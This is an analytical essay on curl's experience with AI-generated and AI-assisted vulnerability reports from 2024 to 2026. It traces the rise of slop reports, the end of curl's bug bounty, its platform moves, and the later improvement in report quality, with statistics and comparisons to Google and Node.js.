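Aisle found some security flaws. On 23 September Fort reported that curl, when built with the wolfSSH library, failed to check a server's identity during encrypted file transfers. An attacker who could intercept the connection could pose as the server. The curl team rated the flaw low severity, and it earned a bounty of 505 USD, according to curl's *missing SFTP host verification with wolfSSH* (2025). The developers removed support for wolfSSH, as they had for Kerberos.

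Four more CVEs followed. In AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, Fort listed all five that his company had found in curl by January 2026, including three of the six that the project fixed in that month's release. He also described most of the thirty or so other issues he had reported as valid security issues. The curl team did not assign CVEs to those issues, and Fort had a company to promote, so the count of five CVEs is more reliable than his description of the rest.

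Even if all five had been among the 809 entries, they would make up 0.6 percent. Stenberg (2025) noted in *A curl 2025 review* that none of the nine vulnerabilities curl published that year, from any source, was rated above medium. Even after the reports curl received had improved, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026* that every new AI analyser found dozens or hundreds of issues in curl, but "rarely actual vulnerabilities".

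### Why curl welcomed lists that it mostly rejected

The scanner lists had a smaller share of useful entries than the reports Stenberg had been complaining about. Of the 69 reports that curl received on HackerOne between January and July 2025, 23 (33 percent) described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, compared with 15 percent of the entries in the scanner lists.

The lists took far less time per entry than HackerOne reports did. Stenberg and Eissing worked through the first list in "only a couple of days". If each worked two ten-hour days, they spent about 12 minutes on each entry and 48 minutes on each bug they fixed. By Stenberg's July estimate, a HackerOne report took at least an hour and a half of the team's time, or four and a half hours for each useful report. Nobody logged the hours in either case, but the difference is large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off.

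Much of this is due to how the findings were presented. Each entry was a possible bug, with a file, line numbers and a short reason, and a developer who disagreed could move on to the next. In a HackerOne report, the reporter claims to have found a vulnerability, usually a severe one, so several people have to examine the report before the team can safely reject it.

One entry on the lists would probably have made a bad HackerOne report. The scanner warned that the function `Curl_resolv` would crash if the calling code left out an argument that the function's description said was optional. The argument was in fact required, and the developers quickly corrected the description. If the entry had been reported as a crash, it would have taken time to refute.

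Rogers took the same approach when he reported bugs one at a time. If he couldn't tell whether an attacker could exploit something, he said he didn't think it was a vulnerability but that it should be fixed. He also worked with Stenberg on the Kerberos problem. He had read the code, so he could answer developers' questions about his findings.

Rogers checked his first fifteen or so reports himself, but only the scanner had filtered the long list. During their interview, Bressers assumed that Rogers had done the checking that slop senders skip, and said that anyone who sent Stenberg a raw list would have ended up on the list of shame. Stenberg and Eissing did the human checking of the long list, which they had agreed to do after the early reports gave them reason to think it would be worthwhile. Slop senders give the team the same job without asking and present their reports as already checked.

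The two groups differ less clearly in their financial motives. Rogers offered his lists without asking for a reward and wrote that no scanner company had paid him for his review. But he said he would accept payment to find flaws in open-source software with a company's scanner and advertise that he had used it. He also got publicity, and admitted that testing curl had been a "calculated decision" because the project was famous for rejecting AI slop. Aisle first reported through HackerOne and earned a bounty, and both companies used curl's name in their marketing. Rogers and the companies stood to gain only if their findings were good, because a false one would have embarrassed them in public, while someone with a new HackerOne account had little to lose.

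curl also had developers with time to read the lists. Bressers worried that sixty bug reports would overwhelm a maintainer with one hour a week, and Rogers had seen something like it happen. A few years earlier he had sent about fifty issues, which he had found without AI, to the developers of Squid, a program that passes on web traffic. They thanked him but had neither the time nor the money to fix them. He helped with patches, and it took two and a half years to get through them all.

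On 31 October, once curl's developers had their own access to ZeroPath, Stenberg wrote that the team was "somewhat struggling with the flood" of possible problems. The team gave descriptions of some of them to Artiphishell, another AI tool, which reproduced two. The developers immediately dismissed one of the two because curl was behaving as intended.

### What Stenberg changed his mind about

Stenberg had predicted in January 2024 that AI tools would one day find real security problems. The autumn reports fit that prediction but changed his view of how good the tools already were. He told Elektroniktidningen that he was "actually overwhelmed by the quality" of some findings, and he wanted to add AI analysers to the checks that curl runs on every code change.

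He was less excited about what this meant for curl. "I don't consider this new tooling a revolution," he wrote on 10 October, calling it "an excellent new project assistant". People had been impressed when he mentioned a hundred bugs, but curl normally fixed several hundred in each release. He still didn't use AI in his own programming, apart from small experiments, and had found GitHub's AI code reviews "mostly underwhelming". He also thought it was an open question whether it was right to use tools that consume so much energy and are built from other people's work.

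Stenberg did not change how he treated slop. He ended the October post by noting that the useful findings and the "AI slop avalanche" were arriving at the same time, "proving that one AI is not necessarily like the other AI".

In the last week of October, curl received six reports on HackerOne, and none described a real bug. The team labelled three as slop and banned the senders. One of them insisted he had not used AI. Stenberg (2025), in his *[Daniel's week]* email of 31 October, wrote that the report had "a strong AI smell" and that the team did not believe the sender, but added that "we cannot be 100% sure".

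## January 2026: why curl stopped paying for reports

The curl team received six HackerOne reports in the last week of October 2025, twelve in the week before Christmas, and about one a day in January 2026, when the project decided to stop paying for them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, counted 181 reports for 2025, up from 86 in 2024. The number of real vulnerabilities among them hardly changed, with eleven in 2024 and twelve in 2025, according to curl's *Project status dashboard*.

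### The winter reports

In November 2025, Stenberg started drawing a graph of the reports and confirmed vulnerabilities for each year. It showed more reports than ever and the lowest share of real ones in many years, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2025*. He posted a version on Mastodon in December. "This is not working," Stenberg (2025) wrote there, adding that the number of reports was "going through the roof" and their quality "through the floor".

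Six reports arrived in the week to 13 December. The team labelled two of them slop and confirmed one as a vulnerability. That brought the number of vulnerabilities waiting for curl's January release to three, all found by researchers using AI-powered tools, according to *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. None of the next week's twelve reports was real, but better ones sent by other routes, including email, led the team to a fourth vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* that he felt he had done nothing that week except handle security reports.

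Curl received nine more reports in Christmas week, and one of them was real. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* that senders now almost always used AI, which nearly always made the reports longer than necessary. The longest that week had 736 lines, when twenty would have been enough.

Reports kept arriving over the holidays, which Stenberg thought were possibly the most intense period of the year. Four came in the first two days of January. Many recent reports were about "CRLF injection". CR and LF (carriage return and line feed) are the two characters that end a line in many internet protocols. If an attacker can insert them into data such as a user name, the receiving server treats whatever follows as a new line and may run it as a command. This is a serious flaw in a website that accepts text from strangers, but with curl, the person supplying the data is normally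 the user, who could have sent the extra line anyway. Stenberg had never heard an actual user complain about it. The team updated its disclosure policy to explain that curl mostly does not try to prevent it.

Unlike the HTTP/3 report, which included an invented function, a report like that describes something curl really does, but the sender has misunderstood who the attacker would be. People made this kind of mistake long before chatbots, though a chatbot that recognises the pattern can also make it.

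On 7 January curl published six vulnerabilities with its new release, two-thirds as many as in all of 2025. The team rated them low or medium, and Stenberg noted that none was a typical C mistake, so they could have occurred in any programming language. By contrast, most of the false reports on his slop list in July had alleged memory errors. The bounty program, then in its last month, rewarded five of the six January findings, according to the dashboard, with four payments of 505 USD and one of 2,540 USD.

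The following week began with seven reports within sixteen hours. None was a vulnerability, though some described what Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* called "true and proper bugs", and the team needed a good while to deal with them all. By then the team had received 20 reports in 2026. By 25 January the total was 25, with four labelled slop and none confirmed as a vulnerability.

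### From a pull request to the closure

On Wednesday 14 January, Stenberg opened a pull request to remove the bounty from curl's documentation and mentioned it on Mastodon. The proposed text said the bounty had tempted people to invent problems "in bad faith", according to Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop* (2026). curl would also stop helping researchers collect rewards from anyone else.

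Reporters noticed the pull request almost at once. Stenberg told the German site heise online that it was technically still only a proposal. When a Mastodon user doubted that the change would stop the slop, Stenberg answered that nothing could, but removing a strong incentive might slow it down. In his email of 16 January, he described the target more broadly as badly researched reports, "AI generated or not".

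A week later the pull request was still open, and the news had spread widely. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 23, 2026*, complained that people were asking him questions he had planned to answer in a blog post. That post, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, appeared on 26 January. The project merged the change, and the bounty closed on 31 January.

In the post, Stenberg listed eleven articles about the decision. Eight of their headlines named AI slop or AI-generated reports as the cause. Neowin wrote that most of the AI-generated reports were nonsensical and did not mention that some of January's reports had described real bugs. Other outlets mentioned the real bugs, including ITPro in *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026), TechRadar in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) and Rudra in *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program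 Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) relayed a remark from Elektroniktidningen that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A reader who saw only the headlines would have missed this and two of the three reasons Stenberg gave.

The programme ended with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and, according to the dashboard, 101,020 USD in rewards. Stenberg was "quite happy and proud" of this and thanked HackerOne and the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid the rewards since 2021. The fund had also given curl a share for each flaw, so ending the bounty did not save the project any money.

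curl stopped offering rewards for flaws of any severity. It also left HackerOne and asked people to use GitHub's private reporting function or to send an email. In both cases the security team would still receive the report confidentially. Stenberg gave two reasons for leaving the platform: curl no longer needed it without a bounty, and the move would make the change more obvious. He expected that it would become harder to publish the rejected reports, as the team had been doing on HackerOne, and had not yet worked out how to continue. He again decided against charging a fee, at least for the time being.

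### The threat of public ridicule

The project would continue to ban people who sent slop and to ridicule them publicly. It now announced this in its security.txt, a standard file in which a website explains how to report vulnerabilities. The project warned there that "we will ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting the team's time on "crap reports". After a subscriber to a security mailing list recommended mentioning the file, Solar Designer (2026) copied its whole text to the list in *Vulnerability management and Open Source*. In the file, the project also promised to thank and publicly credit people who reported confirmed problems. It already said there that it paid nothing for reports, although the bounty had six days left.

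In the week of the pull request, Stenberg had a long discussion with someone he had ridiculed. This person had sent an AI-generated report through HackerOne, and Stenberg had linked to it on Mastodon. The sender told him that his language and the exposure had "ruined their professional life".

Stenberg thought this was exaggerated. He did not know the person's name, sex or even continent, only an alias that had appeared on one report. He had mocked so many reports that readers of his email could not tell which sender he meant. He also defended the practice, writing that nobody should report a vulnerability without understanding it and being able to reproduce it, and that exposing people who do is "one of the better ways to get the message through". He believed he had a right to make fun of them and to be angry. ITPro overstated his position when it wrote that naming and shaming seemed to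 be the only option.

He also had doubts. The discussion reminded him that these senders are often ordinary people misled by AI, who might learn from the experience. A sender might be a teenager who had made one mistake and would go on to do excellent work. "I also need to be restrained," he wrote. But a few lines later he was looking for a way to keep "showing off the worst offenders" after leaving HackerOne.

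His point about anonymity is only partly convincing. Researchers on HackerOne collect points, invitations and bounties under their aliases, so damage to an alias can hurt them professionally even when nobody knows who they are. Someone whose alias has only one report has little to lose, so shaming can do little to deter them. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg said in his conference talk on 1 February that public shaming had worked to some degree but not enough to end the reports.

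The threat also worried people it was not meant for, such as Rogers, who had hesitated to report his findings for fear of the slop list. The team also sometimes had to guess whether a sender had used AI, as with the one it banned in October. A mistaken accusation on Mastodon, where Stenberg has a large audience, is harder to take back than a mistaken private ban.

Publishing the false reports is easier to defend than the mockery. The reports show other maintainers what to expect and let anyone check whether the team judged a report fairly, and they would do both without the jokes.

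### Was it really fewer than one in twenty?

Stenberg wrote in his closing post that more than 15 percent of submissions were real in previous years, but that the rate "plummeted to below 5%" starting in 2025. The dashboard lists the numbers for each year in columns without headings, but they match the totals he published elsewhere.

| Year | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Confirmed rate | Labelled AI slop |
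|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, from April | 97 | 5 | 5.2% | |
| 2020 | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | |
| 2021 | 74 | 13 | 17.6% | |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 | 28.4% | |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 | 17.6% | 2 |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 12.8% | 6 |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 | 6.6% | 37 |
| 2026, to 25 January | 25 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

The rate for 2025 was 6.6 percent, or one in fifteen. Adding the 25 reports from January lowers it to 5.8 percent, still above 5 percent. Stenberg may have remembered the figure of about 5 percent that he gave in July. He may also have divided the nine vulnerabilities that curl published in 2025 by the 181 reports, which gives 4.97 percent, but that leaves out some vulnerabilities that were reported in 2025 and not published until January. The rate had fallen a long way, but Stenberg overstated the drop, and he did so even more at the conference, where he spoke of one in 20 or 30.

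His figure for the earlier years is accurate as an average. From 2019 to 2024, 76 of 500 reports were real, or 15.2 percent. But the rate varied widely from year to year, and the lowest rate of any full or nearly full year was in 2019, before chatbots could have written any of the reports. That year, people ran their standard scripts on the newly opened programme. curl received about two and a half reports a week in 2019 that were not vulnerabilities, and a little over three a week in 2025. The 2025 reports took more work, because the team could dismiss most of the early ones within minutes.

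The yearly total also doesn't show how much faster reports arrived from August on. Stenberg had counted 69 by 1 August, and another 112 came in the last five months, which raised the pace from 2.3 a week to 5.2. About 20 percent of the later reports were labelled slop and 6 percent were real, almost the same as before August. Stenberg wrote in December that quality was going through the floor, but it had been that low since the spring.

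### The three reasons

Stenberg's closing post listed "three bad trends". The first was AI slop. He wrote of a "serious mental toll" and of reports "hampering our will to live". The second trend was that reports without obvious signs of AI had also become worse. The third was an attitude he had begun to notice among reporters, who tried to "poke holes" in curl instead of helping to improve it.

curl received 95 more reports in 2025 than in 2024, and labelled slop accounts for 31 of them. The other 64 belong to the second trend. Among reports without the label, the share of real vulnerabilities fell from 11 in 80 (13.8 percent) to 12 in 144 (8.3 percent), so Stenberg was right that these had become worse as well. He presumed that AI had misled their senders too and that they had hidden it better. That is plausible, since he had written in December that senders almost always used AI. It also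 means that by the end of 2025 the slop label no longer separated AI-written reports from human ones. It marked the reports in which the sender's carelessness was easiest to see.

Stenberg called the third trend a feeling, and nobody counted it. He described people who twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability and argue for it at great length, but do not write a fix. The bounty partly explains this behaviour. It paid for vulnerabilities but not for patches, and it paid about five times as much for a medium flaw (2,540 USD) as for a low one (505 USD). Reporters could therefore earn far more per hour by arguing about severity than by fixing the code.

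Stenberg pointed out that curl did not have the same trouble with pull requests, although other projects did. A proposed code change has to pass more than 200 automated jobs, which build curl and test it in different configurations, and no developer needs to look at the change until it passes. A security report, however, is a claim in prose, which someone has to understand before testing it.

A commenter on Tsai's blog expected AI enthusiasts to say that curl should have used AI to filter the reports, and suspected that they were right up to a point. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *From Reviewers' Lens*, using 9,942 published HackerOne reports, 180 of them from curl. They gave language models the text of a report and asked whether it was valid. On their test set, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised only 28 percent of the invalid reports and wrongly rejected 9 percent of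 the valid ones. A filter with those error rates would have passed most of the slop on to the curl team and discarded some real vulnerabilities. The models could not see the program's source code, where the team usually found the answer. Newer models with access to it would probably do better.

### Had researchers already found the easy flaws?

Stenberg also suggested that the confirmed rate may have been low because researchers had found the "low hanging fruit" in the bounty's first five years, leaving fewer real flaws to report.

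This fits 2022 to 2024, when the number of reports stayed at around ninety a year but the number of real vulnerabilities fell from 23 to 11. The share of reports confirmed fell by more than half. Slop contributed little to that fall, since the team labelled only eight reports as slop in 2023 and 2024 combined. In 2025 the share halved because the number of reports doubled, while the number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose by one.

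So the fall from 28 percent to under 7 percent happened in two steps, and only the second coincides with the flood of reports. Part of the first step may be chance, because 2022 was an unusually good year.

"Easy" here means easy for people using the methods of the time. Of the five January vulnerabilities for which the dashboard lists a reward, four had been in curl for more than seven years and one for eighteen. Researchers could have earned money for finding them since 2019 but had missed them. The AI tools that found at least three of that month's six vulnerabilities were evidently finding flaws that earlier methods had missed, and a project that stops paying just as such tools appear may be giving up more than one would expect from its recent record. Stenberg believed that the best reporters would keep reporting flaws to curl even without payment.

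### The price of an attempt

The bounty officially ended on a Saturday. The next day Stenberg gave the closing keynote, "Open Source Security in spite of AI", at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 6, 2026* that all 1,500 seats were taken and the organisers turned people away.

He told the audience that a security report used to take time and effort from both the sender and the maintainers, and that AI had made the sender's part almost effortless. He called sending such AI-generated reports "terror reporting". He also described what AI did well. For example, he said the new analysers read the code of other libraries that curl uses and notice when curl makes a wrong assumption about the data it gets back. Ordinary analysers look only at curl's own code. He said the fixes that AI proposed were never good.

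To a sender interested only in money, a report is worth sending if the reward, multiplied by the sender's estimate of the chance of getting it, is greater than the cost of writing the report, including the value of the sender's time. curl's average reward was about 1,160 USD. If a chatbot reduces the cost of a report to one dollar, a report is worth sending even if only one in a thousand succeeds. If the sender has to spend two days reading C code, at a cost of perhaps 500 USD, the chance has to be better than two in five.

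Many senders would also have overestimated their chances of being paid. Someone who trusts a chatbot's answer and thinks it describes a critical flaw worth up to 10,000 USD has a strong incentive to report it.

Removing the reward makes *R* zero, so no report is worth sending for money, however little work it takes. This affects careful senders as well as careless ones. A researcher who used to spend two days on curl for a good chance of 1,160 USD can now spend them on a project that pays.

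The yearly figures give a rough idea of how much the money mattered. Rewards rose considerably after the Internet Bug Bounty took over the payments in September 2021, but the number of reports grew only moderately, from 74 that year to 81 in 2022 and 102 in 2023, and more of them were real than before. In 2025 the number of reports doubled, although rewards for low and medium flaws stayed close to the autumn 2024 amounts in *curl bug-bounty stats*. Higher rewards therefore don't explain the flood, but reports had also become easier to write. Money may still have contributed, because a reward that once attracted only people with some skill is enough to attract anyone when a report takes almost no effort.

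### Other programmes that paid

Stenberg also had a comparison from HackerOne, in which reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous four quarters. Reports to other open-source programmes in the same group, such as those for the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails and Node.js, had not risen meaningfully, and for some they had declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that the prospect of a reward was "a big part of the explanation".

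The comparison does not support this suspicion, because the other programmes also paid bounties and were not flooded with reports. Something else must explain why curl was hit harder, and Stenberg left that question open for "further speculation and research".

There are several possible explanations. curl is one of the best-known open-source programs, and by 2025 it was also famous for receiving slop reports, so the publicity may have attracted more people looking for a target. It is written in C, so a chatbot can always suggest a buffer overflow, while Ruby handles most memory management itself. The rewards may also have differed in size. HackerOne's comparison covers only the number of reports, so it can't show which of these explanations are right. It was also soon out of date for Node.js, which had its own surge of reports around the turn of the year.

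In a question after the FOSDEM talk, an audience member said that their project had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600 percent increase in such reports. This is one person's account, and a small project could reach that figure by going from one report to seven. But if the account is accurate, it shows that these reports can increase without a bounty, so ending one may not reduce them.

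People also report vulnerabilities for reasons other than money. A CVE with their name on it looks good in a job application, and a high HackerOne score may make a project more likely to accept their next report. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to do better in borderline cases. curl's decision ended both the payments and the score, which has no equivalent on GitHub, but kept the public credit.

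Larger organisations had the same problem. Later in 2026, ITPro reported that Google had paused its bug bounty for open-source software because of "a significant rise in automated submissions", most of them invalid.

Stenberg wrote that there was a "non-zero risk that our guesses are wrong". If the reports kept arriving at the same rate, he wrote, the project would take further steps. He did not rule out bringing the bounty back.

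In August 2025 Stenberg had wanted to change one thing at a time, first the platform and then the rewards. In January he changed both together to send a clear message, which also made it harder to find out whether he was right. A fall in the number of reports could have come from the missing rewards or from leaving a site where bounty hunters look for targets. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without bringing back the rewards, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again*.

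## What happened to the reports after the payments stopped

In January 2026 curl received about one security report a day, and by the 25th the team had not confirmed any of them as a vulnerability. In April the rate was about the same, but roughly one in six or seven reports was real. In between, the project had stopped paying for reports, moved to GitHub and moved back to HackerOne. Stenberg attributed the improvement to something other than ending the rewards, although he had suspected that they were a big part of the problem.

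### A month on GitHub

The number of reports fell as soon as the bounty closed. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it was too early to conclude anything, because the drop might be a temporary effect of leaving HackerOne. The new inbox on GitHub had already received some AI slop, as well as a report of a real vulnerability that had been in the code for over two decades.

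GitHub's private reporting function suited the team badly. It emailed the full text of every report, which could leak an unfixed flaw, and the team could not turn this off. The team also could not enter its own CVE numbers or write comments hidden from the sender. Bad reports were harder to deal with because the team could not label a report as slop, block its sender directly or publish it after rejecting it. Email would have been no better, because the team would have lost track of open reports.

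On 25 February Stenberg called the move a mistake and announced that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. He wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", but he was unsure why. He thought the senders, whom he called "sloptimists", might not yet have worked out where to send their reports, in which case they would start again once curl returned to HackerOne.

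On 1 March curl returned to its earlier platform but still paid no rewards. This tested whether the lack of rewards had caused the February drop in reports. If it had, the number of reports should have stayed low.

### As many reports as in January, but better ones

It did not stay low. On 22 April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that the confirmed rate had recovered to 15 or 16 percent. His description can be set beside the counts on curl's dashboard:

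| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.7 | 12.8% |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 6.6% |
| January 2026, to the 25th | 7 | 0% |
| March and April 2026 | about 7 | 15–16% |

The second week of April was typical, with seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

Curl received reports as often in April, when it paid nothing, as in January, when senders could still hope for a reward. The quality of the reports had improved, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the share of reports identifying a vulnerability had been the same in January as in April, the probability of finding none among 25 reports would have been under 2 percent.

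More of the other reports were useful too. Stenberg (2026) wrote in a later post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that about 43 percent of reports described an ordinary bug for most of 2026, up from 26 percent in the first seven months of 2025. Ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities together accounted for almost three reports in five.

The remaining two in five still come to about three reports a week. In 2025, curl received a little over two a week that described neither a vulnerability nor a bug, if the share from the first seven months held for the whole year. So the team probably had at least as many reports to turn down as before, although fewer were invented. Some were about behaviour that curl's documentation had explained poorly. Others repeated a flaw that someone else had just reported, because several people were running the same tools.

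### More than one a day

Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day on average, four to five times the 2024 rate. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, with half of the release cycle left. He expected curl to have published thirty vulnerabilities by the middle of the year, compared with nine in all of 2025.

In July 2025, Stenberg had feared that ending the rewards would drive away professional researchers. Some may have left, but curl received far more real findings after the rewards ended than it ever had while offering them.

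These reports took more work than slop, because a real flaw also needs a patch and an advisory. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk that October, Stenberg (2026) gave the time per report as "hours to days" and noted that better reports take longer. The fix itself was usually quick, but very few senders offered one.

Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the HackerOne list. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours, and he was worried about the other members of the team. The slop had angered him because it wasted his time, but this work was worth doing and he felt obliged to do it, which made it harder to stop.

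### July without reports

On 15 June the project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). It would close its HackerOne form and ignore reports sent by email. Only customers with a paid support contract could still get help. The team also postponed version 8.22.0 by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for anything that piled up during the break.

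The pause was risky because attackers could keep using the same AI tools while the curl team was on holiday. The rules for organisations that assign CVE numbers also require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg said the body above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency.

In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg recalled only one report during the break, which was sent to his private address and which he ignored. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to features they had neglected. No company bought a support contract to be covered during the break, so he concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may instead not have noticed the break or not have wanted to pay. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything.

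The month is weak evidence about why people send reports, because a closed submission form blocks good and bad reports alike. Stenberg was also on the security teams of other projects that had kept accepting reports, and reports to those projects had hardly slowed down.

### "The slop is gone"

In mid-October curl received about ten reports a day for several days, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. He had set aside free time on a Saturday to catch up, but then spent most of the week sorting new reports.

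The team responded by making reports of minor flaws public. From 26 October, reporters had to post anything below "high" severity in curl's public bug tracker on GitHub, where anyone could help assess and fix it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) called this a survival measure and wrote that the team could quickly rate over 90 percent of recent reports below "high". Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is out, but when several people find the same flaw with the same tools within days, keeping it secret protects users less than it used to. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, had made that argument about his own project, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

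People who heard Stenberg complain about the flood of reports often told him to ignore the slop. He replied on 22 October in Stenberg (2026), *"ignore the slop"*. They used "slop" for anything made with AI, but he no longer used the word for curl's reports, because these were "typically accurate and correct". Invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, and ignoring the rest would leave real vulnerabilities open.

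He also wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. He judged this by their language, length and detail. The same kind of evidence had left the team unsure about the sender it banned in October 2025. A wrong guess now did less harm because the team no longer banned people on that basis.

The reports still had faults. They ran to hundreds of lines and repeated themselves, and the AI tools were bad at distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, though Stenberg added that human reporters were too. But the reports often included a working script that triggered the problem. The false reports of 2023 and 2024 had lacked such a script, and the HTTP/3 report had included a fake one.

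A scan that the AI company Anthropic ran at curl's request shows the same strengths and weaknesses. It produced 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November. The team accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was wrong and dangerous, because its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described.

The figures became harder to compare after the switch to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* that the week to 21 November brought eight reports and no vulnerability. That could easily happen by chance even at the April rate. By December he found the reports difficult even to count.

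### Was it the money or the tools?

Under a social media post about *High-Quality Chaos*, a reader called luc asked what curl had changed, since the text did not explain why report quality had improved so suddenly in March. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Taken literally, the first half is wrong, because curl had ended its rewards on 31 January and changed platforms twice. Stenberg was more careful in LinkedIn remarks that Elektroniktidningen quoted, saying the improvement was "primarily because the tooling has improved". He argued that HackerOne had done nothing new that could explain it, and that countless other projects had seen the same change, including many that were not on HackerOne. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him in the discussion.

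This is a good argument against blaming the platform, but a weaker one against blaming the payments, which he did not mention in the quoted remarks.

curl's own record cannot settle the matter. In January it had rewards, HackerOne and mostly bad reports. In February it had neither rewards nor HackerOne, and few reports. From March it had HackerOne without rewards, and many good reports. What is missing is a month in which curl offered rewards to people using the tools of spring 2026. Such a month might have brought the same good reports with a layer of slop on top, or no slop at all.

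Node.js offers the closest comparison. In February it was still on HackerOne and still offering rewards, and its reports rose steeply while curl's fell. So leaving HackerOne, ending the rewards, or both kept reports away from curl for a few weeks. But Node.js soon stopped paying too. By early April the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded rewards for both projects, had paused its payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's reason, that AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. If curl had kept its bounty, it would have needed another source of money that spring.

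### Reports that never earned a reward

Ordinary public bug reports are another comparison, since people who file them don't normally expect to be paid. If those reports also improved, better tools are a more likely cause than the end of payments.

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. The researchers used one language model to classify each report and the maintainers' replies, ran a second over the same material, and had three people settle the disagreements. They counted a report as involving AI if AI had found the bug or helped with the report, or if a maintainer suspected it had.

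The share of such reports rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Of those that maintainers ruled on, the share they accepted as valid grew by almost five percentage points per quarter. This supports Stenberg, because no change in rewards explains it.

The improvement may be overstated, because maintainers reached no clear verdict on 43 percent of AI-involved reports in 2024 and 52 percent in 2026. If they tend to leave doubtful reports undecided, the reports they do decide will look better than AI-involved reports as a whole. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, AI-involved reports were no more likely to be valid than others. Maintainers confirmed a smaller share of reports about bugs that AI had discovered by itself, and the rejected ones more often contained false claims.

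The odds of a report being judged valid were more than twice as high when AI had helped to reproduce the problem, but no higher when it had helped to write the report. AI-generated test cases still needed checking, since maintainers rejected 24 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of other test cases.

The study mostly covers ordinary bugs, and the gradual rise it found does not look like curl's jump from zero to 15 percent within a few months. The end of the rewards could therefore still explain some of that jump.

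### Google still paid, and still got invalid reports

Programmes that kept paying provide evidence that money mattered. Bugcrowd, a platform for paid bounties, received more than four times its usual number of reports during three weeks in March. Most of these reports were false alarms or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Curl's reports improved that same month.

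Google had paid between 100 and 31,337 USD for reports of flaws in its open-source software since 2022 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). In March 2026 it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). From 1 October it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in early 2027 and meanwhile pointed researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

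If better tools had been enough to end the slop, Google should have benefited too. People reporting bugs to Google could use the same tools as those reporting to curl, and they had a reason to submit reports that might be wrong.

But Google gave no figures, and "not valid" can mean several things. About 85 percent of curl's April reports were not vulnerabilities either, yet Stenberg called the reports high quality because so many described real bugs. A programme that pays only for vulnerabilities might reject those bug reports as invalid. Google may have received much more slop than curl, or a similar mixture that it described more harshly.

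Better tools probably explain most of the good reports, since curl had never received so many while it paid for them. It is harder to say why the bad ones disappeared. People who only want money now have no reason to send curl anything, however good the tools are, and evidence from the paid programmes suggests that such people were still active.

### Which predictions held

In a January 2024 post, Stenberg predicted more AI-generated rubbish, and for two years he was right. He did not foresee that these reports would then almost disappear within a few months. He also predicted that AI tools would come to find real security problems, which came true more fully than he had expected.

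He had also suspected that maintainers would learn to dismiss reports that sounded AI-generated. They did so in 2025, but if they had still done so by autumn 2026, they would have rejected every report, including reports of real vulnerabilities.

Stenberg's remark that even a tiny human check would greatly improve the results still seems sound. Liu and colleagues tested something similar by following their own advice on reproducing and verifying bugs before reporting 53 that AI had found. Maintainers accepted 70 percent, compared with 26 percent in the dataset. At curl, the tools could now often show that a bug existed, so the missing check was mostly a person's judgement of whether an attacker could use it.

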